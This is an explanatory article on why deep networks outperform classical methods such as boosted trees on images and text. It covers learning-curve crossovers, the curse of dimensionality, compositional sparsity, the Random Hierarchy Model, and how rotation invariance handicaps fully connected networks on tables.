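# When deep learning beats classical machine learning: the roles of data scale and high-dimensional inputs

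## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a program finds a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The examples pair inputs, such as photographs or the rows of a table, with the right answers, and a learning method uses them to fit a model that predicts the answers for new inputs. Classical machine learning methods, which include linear models, kernel methods, random forests and boosted trees, work from features, which are measurements of each example that people have chosen. Deep learning trains multi-layer neural networks, which learn their own features from raw or lightly processed inputs.

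The usual claim is that deep networks outperform classical machine learning on text, images, audio and video, and that their lead grows with the amount of data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the classic version in a review for *Nature*, writing that deep learning is very good at finding intricate structure in high-dimensional data, and that because it needs little engineering by hand, it can easily take advantage of more data and computation. A comparison table in *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) is blunter. It assigns structured data to traditional methods and unstructured data to deep learning, and adds that with big data the performance of traditional methods "may degrade" while that of deep learning improves. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey of the field's software, still recommended classical methods for most tabular data and estimated that deep networks need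 between 50 thousand and 15 million training examples, a 300-fold range that is too wide to be much use as a threshold.

The claim has two conditions, one on the number of training examples, n, and one on the input dimension, d, which is the number of values that describe each example. Either can hold without the other. A bank may have a hundred million card payments with twenty columns each, and a genetics study may measure twenty thousand genes in two hundred patients. Images and text happened to meet both conditions. The 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a deep network almost halved the error rate, supplied more than a million labelled photographs (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021, *Deep Learning for AI*). Such a success does not show which condition mattered. Adding features can make a classifier worse, a long-known effect described in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021),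 which also cites theoretical work in which the ratio d/n matters more than either number alone.

### Chosen features and learned features

For example, each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. In a classical pipeline, a person first writes code that turns the 784 numbers into a few informative features. *What is deep learning?*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, suggests counting closed loops (an 8 has two, a 1 has none) or taking histograms of the pixels along rows and columns. A learning method then fits a rule to these features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A kernel method uses a similarity formula to compare the new digit with training digits. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by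 simple tests such as "more than one loop".

The results table in LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* gives an idea of how much human knowledge can improve a classical method. Nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by the most similar stored images, misread 1.73% of the test digits when the images had been straightened, cleaned and blurred. Adding one-pixel shifts to the preparation reduced the error to 1.33%, and two-pixel shifts reduced it to 1.22%. A version that matched descriptions of the digits' outlines reached 0.63%, and one that allowed for bending and stretching reached 0.52%. The learning method stayed much the same throughout, and most of the gain came from knowledge of handwriting. Classical methods can therefore do very well on images, at least when the images are small, tidy and much studied.

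That knowledge does not apply to every problem, however. Counting loops does not help tell a Samoyed, a white dog, from a white wolf, an example from the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may look almost alike. A linear classifier on raw pixels cannot separate the two animals, so someone has to design good features for each new problem.

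A deep network can take pixels as input with minimal preprocessing. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) did this for handwritten characters. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In a digit classifier, the last layer produces ten scores, one per digit. The weights start at random values, so the first scores are useless. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges,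 and later ones to parts of objects, though nobody programmed them to do so. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and using only the task's own data, so the network must learn from the examples whatever a person would have put into the features.

### Boosted trees

On tables the main classical rival is a set of gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees. Johansson, in *An intuitive explanation of gradient boosting*, sets out the procedure, which is easy to follow with three flats that sold for 100, 120 and 260 thousand:

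1. Start with the same guess for every example, usually the average. Here it is 160.
2. Calculate what the guess leaves over. The errors are −60, −40 and +100.
3. Fit a small tree to those errors. A single split on floor area gives −50 for the two small flats and +100 for the large one.
4. Add the tree's output to the guess and return to step 2. The predictions are now 110, 110 and 260, and the next tree has only −10, +10 and 0 to work on.

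In practice, XGBoost adds only a fraction of each tree's output, often a tenth, which lowers the risk of fitting noise. A random forest also combines trees. XGBoost's guide, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, explains that the two methods differ only in how they train the trees: a forest grows its trees independently, while boosting fits each new tree to the mistakes of the earlier ones.

Boosting still leaves part of the pipeline to people. *XGBoost* (2016), which introduced the boosting program of the same name, reports that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used the program. It also says that analysis of the subject matter and feature engineering played an important role in such solutions.

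### Learning curves and crossover points

A learning curve plots a method's test error, its error on examples kept out of training, against n. To estimate one, a researcher draws several training sets of each size, trains the method from scratch on each and averages the errors. Many people also use the name for a plot of error against training time on a fixed dataset. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the two because longer training on the same examples adds no new information.

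Studies often find that a power law with an offset fits such curves well, according to Viering and Loog, though other formulas sometimes do better. In that form the error is c + a/n^b. The constant c is the plateau that the method approaches with unlimited data, a sets how far above the plateau it starts, and b sets how fast it descends. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is ½ for both methods and that the errors in per cent are:

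classical: 10 + 100/√n

deep: 2 + 500/√n

| Training examples (n) | Classical error | Deep error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 52% |
| 400 | 15% | 27% |
| 2,500 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 2.5% |

The classical method soon gets close to its plateau, while the network starts far behind but keeps improving. Setting the two formulas equal gives 8 = 400/√n, so √n = 50 and the crossover point is n = 2,500.

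Small changes move the crossover a long way. If better features lower the classical plateau from 10% to 6%, the equation becomes 4 = 400/√n and the crossover rises to 10,000. If the network starts with useful features from elsewhere, so that its 500 falls to 180, the crossover drops to 100. If the network's own plateau is 10% or higher, the curves never cross, however much data there is. A figure such as "50 thousand examples" therefore applies only to a particular combination of network, features and task. Mohr and van Rijn describe utility curves, which weigh accuracy against the expense of data and training. If the network's extra expense is worth three percentage points of error, the classical method in the example remains the better choice until n reaches 6,400.

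*Heckerthoughts* (2023) draws the same crossing curves and explains them by prior knowledge. Classical methods have assumptions about the problem built in, which helps when examples are few. But the assumptions are never quite right, and with plenty of data their flaws limit performance. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict a series of crossovers for biomedical data, in which simple linear classifiers lead at first, then a deep encoder, and finally a model that combines images and text.

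The measured crossings that Viering and Loog find most convincing involve much simpler pairs of methods. Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression, a linear method, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the trees ahead on the larger samples. Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a still simpler classifier, and found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. Neither study included a deep network, so crossings seem to occur between simple and flexible methods in general. They are far from universal, although some of the datasets without a crossing may have been too small to reach one. *Wireless Networks Design in the Era of Deep Learning* (2019) shows deep learning's lead increasing as the training set grows, but warns that for small and medium sets the order is not well defined and classical methods often perform slightly better.

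Real learning curves are also less regular than the formulas. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves on 265 datasets, mostly tables, and found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, because either the error rose somewhere as data was added or the gains did not diminish steadily. The share was 27.9% for simple neural networks and 1.9% for gradient boosting, but 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method. The low figure for boosting is hard to reconcile with the idea that classical methods get worse on large datasets. More often, their performance levels off. Yan and colleagues also found that when curves cross, the common shortcut of testing many methods on a small sample and dropping the weakest before using more data can discard the method that would eventually perform best.

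### Which data, and which kind of high dimension

"Data" in the claim may mean the task's own examples or the data used to pretrain the model. A hospital with only 300 labelled scans can start from a network that has already learned useful features from millions of other images, then adjust it using those scans. Bengio and colleagues recommend this whenever labels are few compared with the complexity of the network. The pretraining data does not need labels, since a network can learn by filling in missing words or hidden parts of an image. If a network trained from scratch loses to boosted trees on 300 examples, a pretrained one may still win on the same 300. Recent tabular foundation models extend this approach to tables by pretraining on very many other tables. Data scale still matters in these cases, but much of the data comes from outside the task.

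"High-dimensional" is also ambiguous. It may mean many inputs, or many inputs with a structure that a network can exploit. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere. Convolutional networks have both facts built in. A fully connected layer with 100 units needs 78,400 weights for a 784-pixel image of a digit. A five-by-five convolutional filter needs 25, and the network applies the same 25 at every position, so each image provides hundreds of chances to learn them. Neighbouring columns of a table usually have no such relation. Swapping the age and postcode columns loses nothing, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it look like noise to a person. A fully connected network, the plain choice for table rows, assumes no structure among its inputs. According to the *Conclusion* of Deep Learning with Python, whether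 an architecture works on a problem depends entirely on the match between its assumptions and the structure of the data.

Practitioners call tables "structured data" and images or text "unstructured" because tables have named columns. These terms are confusing when discussing a network's inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others. In that context, a photograph has far more structure that the network can use than most tables do.

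### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Theory can prove that one method needs far fewer examples than another under stated assumptions, but many of its guarantees cover the worst case, and Viering and Loog point out that actual errors can fall much faster. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as n or the order of the inputs, so they can identify a cause, but only for the datasets and networks tested. Benchmarks and contests cover a wider range of cases, but they usually report a single score at a single sample size, which hides any crossover, and contest scores also depend on the team's skill. Field studies in hospitals or laboratories test methods under the conditions that matter to users. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the best systems tend to do worse under these conditions than in the lab. However, the samples in field studies are often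 small, and researchers may tune one method more carefully than the other. Surveys and records of what companies run include costs that accuracy tables leave out, but they may not show whether a firm keeps its boosted trees because they are better or because nobody has had time to try anything else.

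## Theory of how deep networks cope with high-dimensional inputs

A learning method that assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs needs a training example near every input it may be given. This is easy with one or two input values, but with hundreds, almost all inputs are far apart, and the amount of data needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

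To derive it, scale every input value to run from 0 to 1 and divide the space of possible inputs into cells with sides of length δ. If δ is 0.1, one input value gives 10 cells, two give 100, and d values give 10^d. In general there are (1/δ)^d cells, and a training set needs about that many examples to put one in each. Solving n = (1/δ)^d for δ gives the typical distance from a new input to the nearest of n examples:

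δ ≈ n^(−1/d)

Halving this distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about 1,000 times for d = 10 and about 10^15 times for d = 50.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, apply the formula to ImageNet, which they say contains about ten million photographs. They cite an estimate that the photographs vary in roughly 50 independent ways, far fewer than the number of pixels. Even with d = 50, ten million examples bring the nearest neighbour only about 28% closer than a single example would. Deep networks still classify these photographs well, so the task must have some structure that the networks use. Theorists disagree about what that structure is.

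### Smoothness and low-dimensional data

Two traditional explanations for how deep networks might cope with high-dimensional inputs are smoothness and low dimension. A smooth function changes gradually, and its smoothness is measured by α, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. Data has low dimension if it lies on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Photographs have this structure, while images made of random pixels do not.

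Smooth functions take less data to learn. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classical result that the best squared error any method can guarantee falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and α measures the function's smoothness. With d = 50, if the function has a limited slope and no further smoothness (α = 1), the error falls as n^(−1/26), and halving it takes about 67 million times as much data. If α is 25, the error falls as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much. Cagnetta and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect 25 well-behaved derivatives in practice.

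A more damaging objection to explaining deep networks' success by smoothness and low dimension is that kernel methods can exploit both properties. These methods compare inputs, so they automatically benefit when training examples lie close together or the answers change slowly as the input changes. If the two properties explained everything, kernel methods should roughly match deep networks on images, but on many benchmark datasets they do not.

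Two other kinds of structure have similar problems. First, the answer may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, but a network with one hidden layer can find those, so this structure doesn't explain why depth would help. Second, the answer may be a sum of contributions from small patches of an image. Convolutional networks can use this locality even without learning features, but such a sum can't represent anything that depends on how distant parts of the image fit together.

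### Functions built from small parts

Composition allows for distant parts. Take a function of eight inputs that combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number is left:

f(x1, …, x8) = h7( h5( h1(x1, x2), h2(x3, x4) ), h6( h3(x5, x6), h4(x7, x8) ) )

The function depends on all eight inputs, but each of its seven parts takes only two inputs. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) calls a function compositionally sparse if each part depends on a small, constant number of variables and the number of parts grows at most polynomially in d.

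*Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) derives how many parameters a network needs to approximate such a function to within an error ε. For functions of limited slope, a shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. A deep network whose connections follow the tree needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the shallow network needs about 10^100 parameters and the deep network about 10,000.

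The proof for the deep network is short. A part with two inputs needs about ε^(−2) units, much as covering a square takes ε^(−2) cells of side ε. A tree that combines d inputs in pairs has d − 1 parts, so the whole network needs about (d − 1)ε^(−2) units. Errors in the lower parts pass upwards, which a constant in the formula accounts for. A tree with 100 inputs has seven levels, so if no part magnifies the errors in its inputs, the errors add up to at most 7ε. Keeping the total below 0.1 then requires each part to be accurate to within 0.1/7, which raises the count from about 10,000 units to about 485,000, still tiny compared with 10^100.

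The figure for shallow networks is the best possible for the class of all functions with limited slope. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network cannot make use of the tree, so it has to treat a compositional function like any other. But some compositional functions are easy for shallow networks. The sum of 100 inputs, for example, fits the tree perfectly, and a shallow network can compute it with a handful of units. To establish a real gap, theorists have to find particular functions that are hard for shallow networks. Eldan and Shamir did so in 2016 for two-layer versus three-layer networks. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves an exponential gap between every pair of adjacent depths.

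All of these results concern the number of parameters or units rather than the number of training examples. A function that a small network can represent may still take an enormous amount of data to find, so the theorem of Poggio and colleagues cannot be used to predict where one learning curve will cross another.

When a network has fewer parameters than examples, statistical theory relates its error to the number of examples, n, and the number of inputs, d. Huang and colleagues describe how, for a function built from two-input parts of limited slope, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−1/2) whatever the value of d, so four times the data halves it. For an arbitrary function of 128 inputs with limited slope, the classical formula gives n^(−1/65), and halving the error takes about 4 × 10^19 times the data. Most modern networks have far more parameters than examples. Huang and colleagues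 extended the analysis to these networks by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. For a tree with 128 inputs, the error falls as n^(−1/44), so halving it could take more than 10^13 times the data. They do not know whether this bound can be improved. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which nobody can guarantee for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step.

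### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues took a more experimental route to the number of examples. They designed an artificial classification task, the Random Hierarchy Model, whose structure they knew exactly, and trained networks on it. The model generates each input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. Here is a version with eight classes, eight symbols at each level and three levels:

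1. Choose a class. The rules assign eight interchangeable pairs of high-level features to it. Choose one of these pairs at random.
2. Each of the two high-level features also has eight interchangeable pairs, made of mid-level features. Replace each feature with one of its pairs, which gives four mid-level features.
3. Replace each of the four in the same way with a pair of low-level symbols. The resulting eight symbols are the input.

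The network receives only the eight symbols and the class. The rules are random but stay the same throughout the task, and no pair can stand for two different features. Cagnetta and colleagues call interchangeable pairs synonyms, which in a picture would be different ways of drawing the same eye. The general model has n_c classes, m synonyms for each feature, s parts in each synonym and L levels, so the input dimension d is s^L, or 2³ = 8 in the example.

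Generating one input takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among eight synonyms, which gives 8^7, or about 2.1 million, different inputs per class and 16.8 million in total. The general formula for the total is n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)). In this version, every string of eight symbols is a possible input, so the data fills the whole space, and changing a single symbol can change the class. A method therefore cannot exploit low dimension or smoothness in this task.

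The error of deep convolutional networks on such tasks stayed high until the training set reached about n_c·m^L examples, then dropped quite suddenly. In the version above, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Two-layer networks needed to train on a sizeable share of all possible inputs. The table shows how the two quantities grow when n_c and m are 8 and s is 2.

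| Levels (L) | Input dimension (d) | Examples a deep network needs | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

Each extra level doubles the input dimension d. The number of training examples the deep network needs grows as d³, while the number of possible inputs grows as 8^d.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested two-layer networks only on tasks with two levels and four inputs, so the shallow-network requirements in the lower rows are extrapolated. However, they gave the shallow networks an easier target. A two-layer network passed if its error fell to 70% of the error from random guessing, whereas a deep one had to reach 10%. Deep fully connected networks also learned the tasks, but they needed about d times as many examples as the convolutional ones. That increase is modest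 compared with the exponential one for shallow networks.

### How a network learns which parts are interchangeable

The number n_c·m^L comes from comparing the strength of a signal with the noise. Suppose the first two symbols of an input are 3 and 5. This pair is a weak clue to the class because the random rules make it more common in some classes than in others. Its synonyms have the same frequencies in every class, since they stand for the same higher feature, while pairs that stand for different features nearly always have different frequencies. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class, provided it has enough examples to distinguish these differences from noise.

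In the version with eight classes, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices lead from a class down to the pair in a given position. There are 64 possible pairs, so an average of eight sequences lead to each one. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, and this variation is the signal. In a training set of n examples, a particular pair occurs with a particular class about n/512 times, since there are 64 pairs and 8 classes. Chance makes that count vary by a fraction of about 1/√(n/512). This noise shrinks to the size of the signal when n/512 = 8, or n = 4,096.

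Gradient descent can do this counting without anyone programming it. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only one pair of symbols. They showed that the first step of training changes the weights for each pair according to how often the pair occurs with each class. Synonyms receive the same change, apart from noise, and so end up with the same internal representation. The next layer then receives four features instead of eight symbols, and repeating the process gives two features and finally the class.

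To test whether full networks did something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs in the input with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed. The second layer's output changed a lot after training on few examples, but hardly at all once the training set reached about n_c·m^L examples. Later layers also became insensitive to swaps of higher-level synonyms at about the same training-set size.

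If the explanation is right, a hierarchy whose small parts give no clue to the label should be very hard to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with a version in which every pair is equally common in all classes. Deep convolutional networks with the right architecture stayed close to random guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The best-known example of such a task is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It has a hierarchical solution, but no single part of the string hints at the answer. Depth thus helps with hierarchies only if their small parts reveal something about the label.

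Cagnetta and colleagues also tried an algorithm that uses these clues with less data than standard training. It trains one layer at a time and explicitly sorts the pairs into groups of synonyms between steps. It needs about √n_c·m^L examples, or roughly 1,450 in the version with eight classes. Someone who knows the structure of a problem can reduce the data needed by building that structure into the method, much as knowledge of handwriting improved nearest neighbours on MNIST. The deep network's advantage is that it learns the synonyms without having them specified in advance.

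### Lazy training

A deep network can also fail to learn features. If a network is very wide and its weights start at a certain scale, each weight needs to move only a tiny distance for the network to fit its training data. The features in the hidden layers then stay close to their random initial values. Theorists call this lazy training. In the limit of infinite width, a lazy network is equivalent to a kernel method whose fixed similarity formula is known as the neural tangent kernel. With a different scaling of the weights, the hidden layers change substantially during training, and the network learns features.

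Cagnetta and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture in both the feature-learning and lazy regimes on tasks with two levels. On small training sets the two versions performed similarly, since the lazy network can also use the clues in local pairs. With more data, the feature-learning network's error fell towards zero, but the lazy network's error did not, even when the training set included nearly all possible inputs. The lazy network could not merge synonyms into a new feature and use that feature at the next level.

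Both networks had the same layers and connections, so the architecture cannot explain the gap between them. Because a lazy network is in effect a kernel method, the experiment also compares deep learning with a classical method that uses the same architecture. The tasks had only four inputs, though, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the advantage on realistic tasks.

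### What theorists have proved

Until 2026, the figure of n_c·m^L examples rested on experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, then proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from about m^L examples. Their method trains one layer at a time, from the input upwards:

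1. Take the first group of s symbols in each example, pass it through a fixed set of random non-linear functions, and use linear regression to predict the label from the results.
2. The prediction is poor, but it is an estimate of how likely each class is given that group. Synonyms get nearly the same estimate, so the estimate can serve as a name for the feature they share.
3. Freeze the layer, apply it to every group in the input, and train the next layer on its outputs. Continue until only one group is left, whose prediction is the answer.

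The main difficulty was to show that small errors in one layer do not grow in the next. Ren and colleagues chose random functions that give nearly the same output for nearly identical inputs and very different outputs for distinct ones, which keeps the groups of synonyms apart. The lowest layer needs the most data because it is furthest from the label and has the weakest signal. Each layer closer to the label needs about m times fewer examples than the one below, so the total is not much more than the m^L examples needed for the lowest layer.

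Each step in this procedure is a regression on fixed random features, a classical method. The procedure's power comes from stacking the steps, so that each regression uses features the previous one learned.

The proof applies only if the network's designer knows s, so that the groups line up with the hierarchy. It also requires that no possible group be too rare and that groups that are not synonyms differ enough in their class frequencies. Ren and colleagues show that such differences are typical of random rules in the setting they analyse. The proof does not cover training all layers together, which is the normal practice.

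The guarantee also includes factors that become negligible only for very large tasks. With eight classes and eight symbols, some of these factors alone multiply m^L = 512 by about 25,000, giving 12.6 million examples, most of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The theorem therefore confirms how the need for data grows, but the evidence for the specific figure of 4,096 is still experimental. Even so, the theorem is a clear advance on a proof by Amit Daniely from earlier in 2026, which, as Ren and colleagues note, required someone to supply the correct intermediate features during training.

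The other half of the claim, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples on the Random Hierarchy Model, remains a conjecture. Ren and colleagues describe the support for it as numerical and heuristic. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves both halves for a different task, learning deep quadratic functions, which apply quadratic formulas to the results of earlier quadratic formulas. Networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the problem size can learn these functions efficiently, but networks of fixed depth and reasonable width cannot even approximate some of them.

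### Whether real data has this structure

One objection is that theorists invented all these functions and datasets. Nobody has shown that photographs or sentences have the structure of the Random Hierarchy Model, or measured m, s and L for them. Real data is also messier than the model, where a pair of symbols never has two meanings. A dark patch in a photograph may be an eye, a button or a shadow.

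Cagnetta and colleagues roughly check their formula against CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need on that dataset. This agreement is weak evidence, because they chose the values that seemed reasonable and the range changes greatly with them. With four levels instead of three, the upper end would be about 500,000, ten times the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

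Studies of trained networks provide some indirect support. Cagnetta and colleagues cite findings that later layers of image networks react less to changes that do not affect the answer, such as slight deformations of the picture. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first formed an internal representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. These results show that networks build up some answers in stages, which is consistent with the theory, but they do not establish that this is why the networks could learn from the data they had.

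Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, try to answer the objection without measuring any data, by arguing that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025) explains the reasoning in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. An efficient program finishes in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with input size, and each step depends on just a few memory cells. Writing out the steps in order produces a circuit with polynomially many gates, each with at most three inputs. That circuit is a composition of small functions, and replacing each gate with a tiny network turns it into a deep network of manageable size. If an efficient program can recognise a dog, the function it computes must have this structure. A trained image classifier is such a program, so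 it is hard to deny that efficient programs exist for tasks that networks already do well.

The argument also covers functions that gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently. Parity and functions used in encryption are examples, since they are easy to compute and therefore compositionally sparse. Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues, who proved a version of the computability result, acknowledge the problem and cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes, then no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit can compute from examples alone. Compositional sparsity guarantees that a suitable deep network exists, but training may never find it.

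Compositional sparsity also does not explain why deep networks would do better on images than on tables. A rule that predicts loan defaults from twenty columns is presumably just as easy to compute as one that recognises dogs, so it is compositionally sparse too. Any advantage that deep networks have on photographs but not on loan records must have a more specific cause.

The Random Hierarchy Model suggests that the useful structure might be a hierarchy several levels deep, in which even the smallest parts give some hint of the answer. This is plausible for photographs, since a patch of fur makes a dog more likely before the network has identified the ears or snout. Text may have a further advantage because written explanations often spell out the intermediate steps, and Danhofer and colleagues note that a compositionally sparse function becomes learnable if there are training examples for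 each of its parts. They also allow that low-dimensional data may be part of the explanation, alongside composition.

Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing their theory on language by checking whether a model starts to treat synonyms alike as its training data grows. The theory predicts that this will happen once there is enough data to detect the correlations between small parts of the text and the correct answer. Researchers could estimate that amount from the text itself.

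## Why the arrangement of inputs matters, in theorems and altered tables

Deep networks may do better on photographs than on loan records because of how the inputs are arranged. Compositional structure cannot explain the difference. A pixel's neighbours are meaningful, while each column of a table has its own meaning. Most mixtures of age and income, for example, mean very little. Some learning methods can use these properties of the inputs, but theorems show that others cannot.

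### Learners that ignore the columns

A rotation replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of them, chosen so that the distances between rows stay the same. Suppose an insurer has rescaled its customers' ages and incomes so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new columns:

u = 0.71 × age + 0.71 × income

v = 0.71 × income − 0.71 × age

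| Customer | Age | Income | u | v | Buys a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | yes |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | no |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | no |

In the original table, a decision tree can pick out the buyers with one split on age. In the rotated table, no single split works, because B and C have the same u, and A and D have the same v. With thousands of customers, the boundary becomes a diagonal line that a tree has to approximate with a staircase of small splits. Rotating back recovers the ages, but the rotated table doesn't show which directions were the original columns.

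A learner is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent have this property. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum such as w1 × age + w2 × income, and if the data is rotated, rotating the weights in the same way gives the same sum. The starting weights are random, with every direction equally likely, so the network is as likely to start with the rotated weights as with the original ones. Gradient descent keeps the two sets of weights related by the same rotation at every later step, however many layers follow.

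Rotation invariance does not separate classical methods from deep ones. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) lists most kernel methods as rotation-invariant, along with logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large squared weights. Ordinary decision trees are not rotation-invariant, and neither is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which limits the total size of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

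Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem with d columns in which the label depends only on whether one column is above a threshold, yet the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to bring its error rate down to ε. A learner that can find the rule "column 1 is above the threshold" must be equally able to find every rotated version of it, which means a threshold on any weighted sum of the columns. It therefore has to estimate about d weights from the data, although only one of them matters. A good feature-selection method needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d, which doubles when the number of columns rises from a thousand to a million.

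Ng trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 columns, only one of them relevant. As the number of useless columns grew, the error stayed low with the L1 penalty, but with the L2 penalty it quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Most tables have far more rows than columns, and many proofs of this kind no longer apply once they do. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that the handicap persists if the data is noisy. In their problem, the target is the first of d columns plus random noise of variance σ², and the training set has m examples per column. The squared error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise, is on average at least

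(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m)

If the noise is as large as the signal (σ² = 1) and there are ten rows per column, this is about 9% of the signal's variance. The figure is almost the same for 100 columns and 1,000 rows as for 1,000 columns and 10,000 rows, so each extra column requires extra rows to keep the error from rising.

A small change to the network largely removes this handicap. Warmuth and colleagues replaced each first-layer weight with the product of two trainable weights. Under gradient descent, these products grow faster as they get larger, so the network learns the useful column before it starts to fit the noise. The proof covers only linear problems, but preliminary experiments with a three-layer network suggested the same effect.

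### Convolutional and fully connected networks

A sufficiently wide fully connected network can reproduce any convolutional network by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. If convolutional networks need less data, the reason must therefore lie in the solutions that training finds, not in those the network can represent.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that convolutional networks need fewer examples on a constructed task. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the label depends on whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent need on the order of d² examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d.

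The d² comes from counting rotations. A rotation-invariant learner must be able to learn every rotated version of the rule, including one for each way of rotating half the inputs relative to the other half. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, each half has 1,536, and a rotation in that many dimensions has 1,536 × 1,535 / 2 independent angles, or about 1.2 million. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so the learner needs on the order of a million labels. The convolutional network already adds up squares within each half, using shared weights, so it has only a few numbers to fit.

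Li and colleagues also tried a version of this task on images, labelling each image by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with ten channels consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer, on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Many networks train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that breaks rotation invariance by adapting the step size for each weight separately. But the order of the inputs still makes no difference to how well a fully connected network learns with Adam. Li and colleagues studied this case using a row of d pixels, two of them white, where the task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any learner for which pixel order makes no difference needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%. For a row of 1,000 pixels, that is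 100 examples, whereas a convolutional network has a 99% chance of learning the rule perfectly from nine.

This theorem also applies to boosted trees, which treat their columns as an unordered set and so face the same lower bound. Ignoring order does no harm on a table, but on an image it discards useful information. The result therefore gives one precise reason why convolutional networks would beat trees on images.

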